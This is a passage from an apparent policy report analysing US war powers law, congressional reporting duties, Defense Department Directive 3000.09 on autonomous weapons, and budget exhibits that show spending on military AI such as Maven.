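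Harold Koh, the State Department's top lawyer, made one of them about Libya in 2011. The United States and its allies had begun bombing Libyan government forces in March, and NATO took command soon afterward. American forces then mostly refueled and supported allied aircraft, though they continued to strike air defenses and to fire missiles from Predator drones. The 60 days ran out in May, and President Barack Obama did not stop the operation or obtain authorization. Koh told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June that the Americans were no longer engaged in hostilities. He gave four reasons, which he said applied in combination:

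1. The mission was limited, since American forces played a supporting part in a NATO operation to protect civilians.
2. The exposure of American forces was limited. They had suffered no casualties and were not in sustained exchanges of fire.
3. The risk of escalation was limited, partly because there were no American ground troops in the fighting.
4. The military means were limited, and American strikes after the handover were modest in number and force.

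Koh added that he might have concluded otherwise if any of these elements had been missing. Earlier practice supported his argument, since executive branch lawyers had long linked hostilities to active exchanges of fire. But the Resolution contains no such test, and critics in both parties objected that firing missiles at a government's forces for months is hostilities in any ordinary sense. The New York Times reported that lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department had also disagreed with him. The main danger of his test was that a later administration could keep only the elements it found convenient.

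The boat strikes showed how that could happen. American forces destroyed the first boat on September 2, 2025, and the 60 days ended in early November. The Washington Post reported that as the deadline approached, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told members of Congress that the strikes were not hostilities. The office's opinions guide the rest of the executive branch. The administration said the forces were mostly using drones launched from ships too far away for the people on the boats to endanger any American. By then the strikes had killed more than 60 people.

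This argument relies almost entirely on one of Koh's four elements, the safety of American personnel. The risk of escalation was also low while the targets were small boats. But the mission did not support an allied operation and had no announced end. The attacks were also the campaign's main activity, whereas in Libya American strikes supplemented those of the allies.

The strongest objection comes from the administration's own account of the campaign. To argue that killing suspected smugglers was lawful, officials said that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the people on the boats were unlawful combatants. If the drafters chose "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict", a campaign cannot easily be an armed conflict without also being hostilities. Yet the administration could continue the campaign without a vote only if it did not involve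 hostilities.

The text supports both sides. Section 5(b) requires the president to end "any use" of the armed forces after 60 days, which seems to cover an attack at any distance. But the Resolution mostly refers to introducing and removing forces, and its 30-day extension is for the safety of troops during a withdrawal. This language fits soldiers on foreign ground better than missiles, which do not return. The interpretive rules in the U.S. Code also provide that "introduction" includes assigning members of the armed forces to command, coordinate or accompany foreign troops who are fighting. The drafters clearly had people in mind, but this definition covers a staff officer who coordinates such troops even if no one is shooting at him, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the Resolution applies only when Americans are in danger.

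If danger to American personnel is the test, the president could use drones and autonomous weapons for months against an enemy unable to strike back, and the 60 days would never start. An operator who controls a drone from another continent faces little danger. An autonomous weapon may have no operator, and the ship or truck that launches it can stay far outside the enemy's range. As ranges grow and machines replace more crews, more operations would fall outside the limit, including some that kill many people.

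The test would matter less in a war against a state. Iran attacked American bases and ships, and in November 2026 Senator Tim Kaine told the Senate that the war had killed dozens of American troops. No administration could plausibly say that no American troops were at risk, whatever share of its strikes came from drones. So the law would constrain a president most when attacking a country that can defend itself, and hardly at all when attacking people who can't. That difference is hard to justify by the Resolution's purpose, because the drafters wanted Congress to judge whether to fight, and American deaths were only one consideration in that judgment.

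Congress might not receive even the 48-hour report. Armed drones over a foreign country seem to trigger the duty to report forces that enter foreign airspace equipped for combat, but an administration that reads "armed forces" to mean people could argue that no forces had entered. The boats were mostly in international waters, where that trigger does not apply.

An AI decision-support system does not directly affect any of these triggers. Software that ranks targets at a headquarters does not change whether a pilot is in danger, so using it neither creates nor removes a duty to report. It may affect reporting indirectly if it allows a small staff to run a long campaign of remote strikes, because it is easiest to argue that the Resolution does not cover such operations.

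### The 60-day limit in the Iran war

The 60-day limit, counted from Trump's report, fell on May 1. He had ordered a ceasefire on April 7, and on April 30 Hegseth told senators that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". The next day Trump took a different position, writing to Congress that the hostilities that began on February 28 "have terminated". Lawfare noted that by giving a start date for the hostilities, he appeared to abandon the familiar argument that the first report had never started the clock. Legal scholar Tess Bridgeman also pointed out this concession in Brookings' *The Iran war and the War Powers Resolution*, and considered the report at the 60-day mark itself unusual.

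If a ceasefire pauses the 60-day clock, the president has only the remaining days when fighting resumes, but if it ends the hostilities, he gets another 60. The text of the law gives no basis for a pause, because a truce is not among the circumstances it lists for extending or removing the deadline. A real end to hostilities would satisfy the law, so the better question is whether they had ended.

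In a letter of June 7, 38 Democratic senators argued that hostilities had not ended, because American forces were still blockading Iranian ports and a blockade is an act of war. The blockade involved more than 15,000 troops, over 200 aircraft and 20 warships. The senators noted that Admiral Cooper had testified in May that an armed conflict continued because of it. They also applied the administration's own standard. The State Department's legal adviser had written in April that a conflict ends only when the facts show a credible intention to stop, but Hegseth was describing American forces as "locked and loaded". Senator Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, disagreed, saying on June 23 that no American forces were engaged in hostilities with Iran at that moment.

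Events favored the senators, because the lull between American attacks was not much like peace. On May 7 American aircraft struck the port of Qeshm and the city of Bandar Abbas, and an official told Axios that this did not restart the war (*Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers*, 2026). On June 9 American forces attacked again after Iran shot down an Army helicopter, and the military called these attacks "self-defense strikes" (Caldwell, *Iran Fighting Intensifies With Congress Divided on War Power Questions*, 2026).

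Larger strikes began on July 7. Trump's notice was dated July 10, after the 48-hour deadline had passed, and his administration saw it as opening a new 60-day window, according to Zengerle (2026) in *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*. If the administration is right, a president can fight for almost 60 days, stop, declare the conflict over and begin again without ever needing a vote in Congress. Even on that reading, the second window closed in early September.

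### The votes, and what *Chadha* changed

By May 1, Democrats in Congress had forced six votes on ending the war and lost them all, according to Roll Call's *Hostilities with Iran terminated, Trump says in war powers letter* (2026). Later votes were closer.

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Measure | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | House | H.Con.Res. 86, directing the president to remove forces from hostilities with Iran | 215–208 | Passed |
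| June 23 | Senate | H.Con.Res. 86 | 50–48 | Passed |
| July 23 | House | A further measure requiring congressional approval for the war | 214–208 | Passed |
| September 24 | Senate | A resolution to end the war | 49–50 | Failed |
| November 19 | Senate | H.Con.Res. 93, a second order to remove forces, which the House had passed on September 15 | 48–51 | Failed |

The vote of June 23 was the first time both chambers had adopted a resolution against the war. Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026) reports that the absence of two Republicans decided the outcome. U.S. Congress' *H. Con. Res. 86* (2026) exempted forces needed to defend the country or its allies from imminent attack. In that day's debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *War Powers Resolution* (2026), Risch correctly predicted that the president would ignore the resolution. When fighting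 resumed, Trump declined to withdraw and treated the new attacks as a separate conflict, according to Representative Larson's office in *As Trump Renews Assault on Iran, Dems Prepare Another War Powers Resolution* (2026).

Risch had a legal reason for his prediction. Section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution allows Congress to order the removal of forces by concurrent resolution. In *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber overturn an official's decision to let an immigrant stay in the country. The Court held that when Congress changes people's legal rights and duties, both chambers must pass the measure and present it to the president, who may veto it. A concurrent resolution does not go to the president, so section 5(c) is widely viewed as unconstitutional, as Just Security explains. Some lawyers reply that *Chadha* is different because a president waging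 an unauthorized war is not using power that Congress granted, so Congress would not be taking back a delegated decision. No court has settled the matter.

Congress responded to the ruling in 1983 by creating a fast procedure for joint resolutions, which do go to the president. They are binding if they become law, but a president who wants to continue a war will veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Opponents of the Iran war never won more than 50 votes in the Senate and 215 in the House. The Senate first passed a resolution under this procedure in December 2018, on the war in Yemen, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019). Roll Call notes that Congress has never used the law to make a president stop military action against his will.

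The concurrent resolution was therefore easier to pass and less likely to have any effect. Kaine's joint resolution had earlier won a first vote 50 to 47, but it would still have had to pass the Senate and the House and survive a veto. The sponsor of H.Con.Res. 86, Gregory Meeks, promised to explore "all legal avenues" to make the administration comply, as Jewish Insider reported in *Senate approves House-passed Iran war powers resolution in largely symbolic move* (2026). Earlier lawsuits are not encouraging. In 2011 a federal judge dismissed a suit over Libya by ten House members because they lacked standing, the right to bring it. After the Senate rejected H.Con.Res. 93, Kaine's complaint that the president had ignored the first resolution was still unanswered, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026).

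Even a binding resolution would not have given Congress any information about AI, because the measures directed the president to withdraw and did not require a report on how the forces had fought. If the 60-day deadline really forced presidents to stop, they would need to ask Congress for authorization to continue, and Congress could attach conditions, as it did for Lebanon. For example, it could require regular reports on how staffs used Maven as a condition of authorizing another year of war. Because presidents can wait out the deadline or restart it, Congress seldom gets to negotiate such conditions.

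### Reports that do not depend on hostilities

Several newer laws require reports that a president cannot avoid merely by arguing that an operation does not count as "hostilities". The most useful, which Congress added in the NDAA for fiscal year 2024, requires the president to report within 48 hours any incident in which American forces are involved in "an attack or hostilities". A drone strike on a boat is an attack even if the Justice Department says it is not hostilities. President Joe Biden delegated the reporting to the secretary of defense.

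This report must include the legal authority for the use of force; its date, place and duration; the forces involved and their mission; and the numbers of combatant and civilian casualties. It goes to the congressional defense committees as well as the two foreign affairs committees, so it reaches the members who oversee military software. No required item is specific to AI, although the president may add any other information he considers appropriate.

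Two exceptions weaken the law. The first removes the need for an incident report if the president has already reported the incident under the War Powers Resolution within 48 hours. A president can therefore replace a report that must count civilian casualties with a letter that need not mention them, as the March 2 letter could do for the opening strikes on Iran. The second covers forces acting under a specific authorization from Congress, if the president has said so beforehand. Neither exception clearly covers the thousands of later strikes in the campaign, which that letter could not have reported. No incident reports on those strikes appear to be public.

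A different law, 10 U.S.C. 130f, covers sensitive military operations. These include operations to kill or capture particular people, whether carried out by American forces or by a foreign partner in coordination with them. The secretary of defense must notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 48 hours. If the operation leaks, he must notify them immediately, which he may do orally if written notice follows within 48 hours. The raids on Baghdadi and Maduro seem to fit the definition, which would have entitled the committees to prompt notice of them. The public learned of AI's role in the raids later, from a book and a newspaper.

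Section 130f does not list what a notice must cover. A notice could satisfy it by reporting that a raid took place and succeeded, without mentioning Maven or Claude. The section also requires the secretary to brief the committees periodically on the "personnel and equipment" assigned to such operations (civic-source, *Section 130f*). Members could fairly insist that equipment includes the software that helped find the raid's target. These exchanges are usually secret, so voters would not learn the answer.

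The president must also report every 180 days on uses of force, under 50 U.S.C. 1550. Congress wrote the law mainly for operations against the groups behind the September 11 attacks and their allies, but it also covers hostilities under any other authority. The reports must include the countries and organizations involved, the legal and factual basis for using force against them, an assessment of the threat they pose and a general description of the status of operations. The president must also provide a briefing in each 180-day period. Members could raise AI at the briefing, but nothing on the list of required contents obliges officials to address it.

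The report under 50 U.S.C. 1549 comes closest to covering the rules for choosing targets. By March 1 each year, the president must report on the legal and policy frameworks for the use of force and justify every change made to them in the previous year. This includes changes in the criteria for designating a group or person as lawfully targetable or as a high-value target. The president must also notify Congress within 30 days of any change. Unlike the other reports, its unclassified part must be released to the public at the same time it goes to Congress, and that part must include each change and the reasons for it.

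If officials decided that a software score above some level was enough to make a person a target, that would change the criteria, and the public should hear about it. But officials could also say that the criteria are unchanged and that software only helps analysts apply them. A system that flags far more people under the same rule would then never appear in the report, however much it affected who died. The law also does not require officials to report error rates, the number of targets a system proposed or an account of any particular strike.

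A rule on how staff must check AI recommendations would, on any fair reading, be a policy framework for the use of force, so the president would have to disclose a change to it. But the policies that Stanley cited to Jacobs in May long predate AI, so if the Pentagon has kept them and written nothing new, the president has no change to report.

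## What must the Pentagon tell Congress about autonomous weapons?

The Pentagon has one policy written for machines that choose targets, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, and Congress has attached three reporting duties to it. The directive dates from November 2012 and was, according to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the world's first policy on autonomous weapons. Horowitz's Pentagon office later rewrote it, and the new version took effect on January 25, 2023. The directive is the department's own order, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

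### Which weapons the directive covers

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank doesn't. A missile fired at a column that an operator has picked out is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile sent to search a valley for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even if both carry the same sensor.

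A weapon can count as semi-autonomous even if its software finds, tracks and identifies possible targets, points them out to the operator, prioritizes the selected ones, times the shot and guides the weapon to its target. The operator only has to keep control of the decision on which targets to engage. The definition sets no minimum for how long operators must look or what else they must check.

AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a copy in an archive of AI laws and policies, lists every type of system the directive does not cover: cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, and autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The last exclusion applies to Maven, as Representative Jacobs pointed out to Stanley in May.

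### How much human judgment it requires

The directive's central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Officials often describe this as requiring a human "in the loop," meaning that a person approves each engagement. In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop. The directive does not use the phrase "in the loop," and Horowitz writes that his office left it out on purpose.

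Horowitz explains the difference with the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it, but if more missiles are coming in than a person can track, the sailor can switch it to an automatic mode in which it fires by itself. Horowitz counts this as human judgment, although nobody approves each shot, because a commander decided to use the gun to protect the ship and an operator decided to switch modes. He applies the same reasoning to a future missile that uses image recognition to find an enemy aircraft and that nobody can recall after launch.

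His objection to "in the loop" is fair. The phrase suggests constant supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles don't get after launch. But the phrase that replaced it is hard to violate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the required judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and according to a 2018 government paper, the appropriate level can vary by weapon, setting or function. So a committee told that a weapon complies with the directive still doesn't know whether anyone examined a particular target.

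More concrete duties support the rule, and they apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. Weapons must go through realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. They must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. Their controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must clearly show what the weapon is doing.

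### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons also need the approval of very senior officials, twice. The process runs as follows:

1. The service or agency that wants the weapon works out whether it needs the review. It can ask a working group of Pentagon policy, legal, technical and testing staff for advice.
2. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They verify that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.
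3. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the three officials must approve again. This time they look for results: demonstrated performance under realistic conditions, trained operators, software that engineers can correct quickly, a way to monitor the weapon in use, and a completed legal review.
4. If the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later change so much that the old approval no longer fits, the weapon goes through both stages again.

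Research, prototyping and experiments come before the first approval, so they do not need it. But a service cannot use an unreviewed weapon in war by calling it a prototype, because "fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use under any kind of acquisition program. Horowitz describes the review as a simple checklist based on existing rules and thinks any sound weapon should pass.

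The directive exempts four groups of weapons from the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with crews, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

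Any autonomous weapon meant to select people as targets therefore needs the review or a waiver, while the Phalanx needs neither. Horowitz defends the exemption for defensive systems, arguing that they have existed for decades and that ordinary reviews keep them safe. But the services decide first whether a weapon is exempt. The directive tells the acquisition under secretary to ensure that Pentagon guidance requires a written record of each exemption decision, once before development and again before fielding. If officials follow the guidance, the Pentagon has a record for every exempt weapon, but Congress has not required copies.

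### The waiver for urgent need

In cases of "urgent military need," the three under secretaries and the vice chairman can each ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The text doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver may last.

Under the earlier version of the directive, a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The 2023 text has no such exception, and the legal review is one of the items that senior officials verify. But a separate part of the directive, which the waiver doesn't reach, still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they buy. The duties on testing and human judgment also lie outside the waiver. On the most natural reading, a waiver removes the senior officials' check that this work was done, but not the requirement to do it. The urgency that justifies a waiver is also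 a reason to cut corners on tests, so an outside check would be most useful in these cases.

### What Congress has asked for

Congress added one reporting duty in each of three successive defense policy laws. All three reports go to the congressional defense committees.

| Law | When a report is due | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| NDAA for fiscal year 2024, section 251 | Within 30 days of a change to the directive | A description of the change and the reasons for it |
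| NDAA for fiscal year 2025, section 1066 | By December 31, 2025, and every year after that until the duty ends on December 31, 2029 | Lists of lethal autonomous weapon systems that officials have approved, exempted by waiver, are still reviewing, or did not approve |
| NDAA for fiscal year 2026, section 1061, now 10 U.S.C. 130g | Within 30 days of a waiver | The rationale, a description of the weapon or technology, and how long the waiver should last |

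The yearly report is the broadest. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, requires dates for approvals and waivers but not for refusals. The first report covers "all relevant time periods, as determined by the Secretary," so the secretary decides how far back it goes. Although Congress titled the section "Reports on approval and deployment," none of the report's four lists has to show where a weapon is or whether anyone has fired it. A committee could argue that the general duty to report on deployment requires more than the lists, but the Pentagon could meet the itemized requirements with only names and dates.

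A year later, lawmakers closed one gap. The amendment in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* adds legal reviews to three of the four lists, so the yearly report must now also include weapons for which the Pentagon waived a legal review. This is useful given the 2023 change to the waiver rule.

The duty to report waivers became law on December 18, 2025, and has no end date, according to the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance* (2025). It appears in one of the Code's two sections numbered 130g. Congress learns the most from a waiver, because the Pentagon must explain itself while the urgent need still exists. But thirty days is a long time in a modern air campaign. If the Pentagon had waived the review for a weapon on the first day of the Iran war, forces could have used it for most of the bombing before the April ceasefire without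 the committees hearing of it.

The yearly reports and the waiver notices must be unclassified, but each may have a classified annex. The statutes don't specify which facts must stay in the unclassified part, so the Pentagon might put almost everything in the annex. The public may not see the unclassified part either, because neither law requires publication.

All of these duties depend on a directive that the Pentagon itself writes. Section 1066 and section 130g also apply to any successor to the directive, so renaming it would not end those duties. But if a new version exempted more weapons from the senior review, those weapons would drop off the yearly lists and would not need waivers. The notice under section 251 would then be the only required disclosure of the change.

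### Has Congress received any of these reports?

The first yearly report was due almost a year ago, but no copy appears to be public, and neither does any notice of a waiver or of a change to the directive. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because it could have given the report to committees that did not release it. The Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress, described the requirement in March 2026 without mentioning a report. It also wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. The lack of public waiver notices is even harder to interpret, since the deputy secretary may not have granted any waivers.

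The Pentagon was once more open about the review. In March 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Before the 2023 rewrite, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The Pentagon became less open once there may have been reviews to disclose. In August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert said that the process had started but that the details were not unclassified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A month later, a spokesperson declined to comment on any particular weapon and gave no reason.

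That silence was the background to section 1066, as DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* explained when the bill appeared in December 2024. In June 2026, six months after the first report was due, DefenseScoop still described the department as largely unforthcoming about which weapons it had reviewed. The Pentagon has good reasons to hide what a new weapon can do, but it is harder to see why the number of reviews should be secret, since it disclosed in 2019 that it had done none. A committee could ask the department to include that number in the unclassified part of the next report, which is due by December 31, 2026.

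### A worked example

Suppose a decision-support system like Maven flags a building as a weapons depot. An officer looks at the imagery and approves the building as a target. A ship then launches a cruise missile, which flies to the building's coordinates and destroys it.

The software is not a weapon system, so the directive imposes no duty concerning it, even if the software is often wrong and the officer relies on it heavily.

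Under the directive, the officer who approves the building counts as the person who selected the target. Anyone who authorizes the use of a semi-autonomous weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the directive doesn't require the officer to record how he checked the recommendation.

The missile steers itself, but only to the target the officer chose, so it is at most a semi-autonomous weapon and exempt from the senior review. The Navy should have tested it and checked its legality when it bought it, perhaps decades earlier. Nobody needed a waiver or changed the directive, so none of the three laws requires the Pentagon to tell Congress anything. A war powers report or an incident report may be due for the operation, but neither has to mention the software.

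Small changes to the example produce different results:

| Change to the example | Status under the directive | What the Pentagon owes Congress |
|---|---|---|
| None | Semi-autonomous, exempt from senior review | Nothing |
| The missile searches an area for any launcher of a certain model | Autonomous, subject to senior review | The missile's name and approval date in a yearly report |
| The Pentagon rushes that missile into service with a waiver | Autonomous, review waived | A notice within 30 days, and an entry in a yearly report |
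| The software sends targets straight to the missile, and no officer chooses among them | Autonomous on a natural reading, because no operator selects the target | An entry in a yearly report, if the Pentagon reads the directive that way |
| The ship's Phalanx shoots down a missile in automatic mode | Autonomous, exempt from senior review | Nothing |

In the second case, the committees would know that the searching missile existed, but not how many times forces fired it or what it hit. The yearly list helps only with the first of the four questions, and even then it shows only that forces could have used an autonomous weapon.

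The directive focuses on weapons because it aims to stop machines from doing things their commanders did not intend. It defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including excessive harm to whatever is nearby. Suppose the building in the example was a clinic. The officer meant to hit it and the missile did, so the weapon worked. The software's mistake led the officer to choose the wrong target, and the directive does little to prevent that kind of error.

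Tying the review to development and fielding makes sense for catching weapon defects, since a fault in a missile's software affects every copy and engineers can best correct it before a war. Reporting every launch to senior officials would be unworkable for weapons that forces fire in large numbers. But the directive also provides for collecting data on systems already in service and for monitoring changes in how and where forces use them. Congress asked for a list of names but not for these data.

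### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump ordered a new version on June 5, 2026. Section 3(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to issue the update and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum replaced a Biden-era order on AI in national security. It calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment, and for testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. A classified annex was due by the same date. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for how their organizations use AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* contrasts this arrangement with accountability to external regulators.

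No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the 90-day deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest version available. In the week of the deadline, a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump's AI mandate*, was still discussing the update as an opportunity for the Pentagon. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have changed its policy without releasing the change. Both the 2012 and 2023 versions are public, so keeping the whole directive secret would depart from past practice, but the administration could put any part it wants to keep secret in the classified annex.

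The reporting law works badly here because Section 251 requires a notice when the secretary changes the directive but not when he misses a deadline to change it. If Hegseth issued the update on September 3, he had to send the defense committees a description and an explanation by October 3. Members of those committees can find out whether he issued it by asking whether a notice arrived. The yearly review could eventually help Congress, because each revision that follows from it would require a new explanation.

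Some members tried to learn the contents in advance. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, sent Hegseth a letter asking for answers by June 26. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent attacks on American troops by autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, or because of "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems." He also asked which staff worked on preventing civilian harm from these systems. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) made the letter public. Gallego told NOTUS the following week that he had not heard back, and no answer appears to be public.

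The Pentagon has meanwhile gone ahead with a much larger plan for such weapons. On September 30 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that will bring together the services' scattered drone programs. An internal memo of November 30 sets October 1, 2027, as its start date (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). By December 31, 2026, officials are to consult Congress on the command's proposed powers to buy and manage equipment. The second yearly report on autonomous weapons is due the same day. Under the memo, the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress doesn't legislate. Still, this month is a good time for the committees to insist on the report, since the Pentagon is seeking their support for the command.

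### Should the directive cover decision support?

Horowitz regards the current policy as strong, and there are good arguments for leaving its definitions alone. The definitions depend on whether a person selected the target, a question that stays relevant as the technology improves. He told NOTUS that his team wrote the 2023 version to adapt to new technology. He thinks the larger danger is that people misread the policy. Some officials wrongly believed that it banned autonomous weapons, and fear of bureaucracy slowed work that it allows. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also favors updating the definitions over replacing them.

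Extending the directive to decision support would also create practical problems. Maps of enemy positions and weather forecasts are decision aids too, so the directive would need a new definition that separates them from Maven. Developers may update targeting software far more often than they redesign a missile. If every substantial change to an algorithm needed approval from three top Pentagon officials, those officials would either delay useful corrections or sign without reading. Decision support also has a safeguard that a missile searching for its own target lacks, because a person can refuse the recommendation.

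Critics question how good that safeguard is. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that an operator without at least a few seconds to think can become a rubber stamp. The directive would still classify that operator's weapon as semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on who makes the decision, not how carefully they make it. A staff that approved hundreds of targets nominated by software at a glance would be no more likely to trigger a senior review than one that spent a day on each.

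*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) is mainly a warning against autonomous weapons, but it describes a friendly-fire incident that illustrates the problem. Ramos, a former Army Ranger, recalls a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009 in which intercepted radio traffic, his snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy. He authorized his men to fire at what turned out to be the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He concludes that in close ground combat AI may inform a decision to kill but must never make it. But in this case an experienced leader did make the decision, and took it seriously, and he was wrong because everything he had been told agreed. Software that combines those reports into one recommendation could make such a mistake more convincing. It could also catch the mistake, as Ramos himself says, by flagging contradictions between the sources. Which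 happens depends on how well the software works, and that is a reason to test it.

The present rules give the target less protection at the earlier step, when software chooses it. The missile in the worked example has to pass realistic tests, have understandable controls and be monitored after it enters service. The directive does not require any of this for the software that chose the building. The Pentagon's general AI principles call for testing and for methods that staff can trace, and other policies may add to them, but nothing required by the three reporting laws would show Congress whether Maven meets them.

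The definitions are sound for deciding which weapons need extra review. Rather than change them, it would be better to extend the duties on testing, controls, training and monitoring to software that nominates targets, while limiting senior officials' signatures to weapons. That would avoid most of the delay. Several bills would move in this direction, including the U.S. Senate's *SAM AI Bill* (2026), which counts intelligence support to lethal targeting among high-consequence uses of AI.

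The Pentagon could also put such rules in a different document. NSPM-11 ordered a separate policy on the governance of AI in national security systems, with its own reporting requirements, and decision support might fit better there. All three of the existing reporting duties are tied to Directive 3000.09, so Congress would have to amend its laws to cover rules on targeting software issued under another title.

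## What do defense budget documents show about military AI?

Maven falls outside Directive 3000.09 because it is not a weapon, but the Pentagon must still ask Congress every year for the money to run it. The request comes with thousands of pages of explanation, most of them public, which are the most regular disclosure Congress gets about targeting software. Officials write these pages to justify the amounts requested, so readers need to know how the Pentagon categorizes its spending to learn much about AI from them.

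### How the Pentagon builds its request

A fiscal year starts on October 1 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. The Pentagon published its fiscal 2027 request in April 2026 under the department's newer name, the Department of War. The top layer of the request is a set of summary tables, one for each major kind of spending, such as the O-1 for operations and maintenance, the P-1 for procurement and the R-1 for research and development.

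The money in these tables comes from appropriation accounts, each of which Congress funds for a stated purpose and a limited time. The Pentagon normally has one year to commit operating money, two years for research money and three years for most procurement money. In principle, then, the account shows whether the military is developing, buying or using something.

The R-1 divides research money into program elements, each with a title and a code. In the code 0604122D8Z, the first two digits stand for research and development, and the last three characters stand for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Each program element has a longer exhibit, the R-2, in which officials describe the work and explain changes since the previous year. For procurement, the P-1 lists line items, the P-40 describes each one, and the P-5 breaks down its costs. The comptroller, the Pentagon's chief budget officer,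 gives the R-1 to the oversight committees and posts it online, according to the preface of the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025).

Each set of budget tables covers three years. The latest lists actual spending for fiscal 2025, the amounts for 2026 and the request for 2027. The bombing of Iran began in fiscal 2026, so Congress should first see the Pentagon's actual software spending for that year in 2027, in the fiscal 2028 request.

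The appropriations committees then write their own bills and attach explanatory statements, which usually give an amount for each line and add instructions. The fiscal 2026 bill became law on February 3, 2026, 25 days before the bombing began. The Department of Defense afterward sent the committees its *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026), which records the starting amounts for reprogramming, or moving money from one line to another. Only large moves need the committees' approval, and the department can usually shift money among projects inside one line without asking. The committees therefore have the least control over the broadest lines.

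### Reading one exhibit

One of the largest AI requests for 2027 is easy to miss. The Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026) has a line item called "Major Equipment, OSW" (Office of the Secretary of War). The main table in the line item's P-40 exhibit gives a total of $213 million for 2027. A second table lists the items inside the line, including "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal Strategy Development" at zero.

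These tables show no money for the AI Arsenal, a plan to build secure data centers and fill them with AI chips, because they cover only the ordinary yearly budget. In the text below them, officials request another $30.5 billion, and a separate summary assigns $29.5 billion of it to the plan. The tables also give no quantities, so a committee can't work out from them how many chips or buildings it would be paying for.

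The missing billions are mandatory funding, one of the two parts of the fiscal 2027 request (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Congress provides the other part, discretionary funding, through the regular yearly defense bills. The Pentagon proposed that Congress provide the mandatory part through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget law by simple majority. Congress had already given the Pentagon money this way in 2025.

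### Following the money for Maven

Maven once had its own program element, titled Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Teams. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) records its move there from another program element. The same office's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2020) lists it under a third code, in a new category for software pilot programs. Officials requested $250.1 million for fiscal 2021 and forecast $121.3 million for fiscal 2024. The program was easy to find in those years, but comparing them required following it through three codes.

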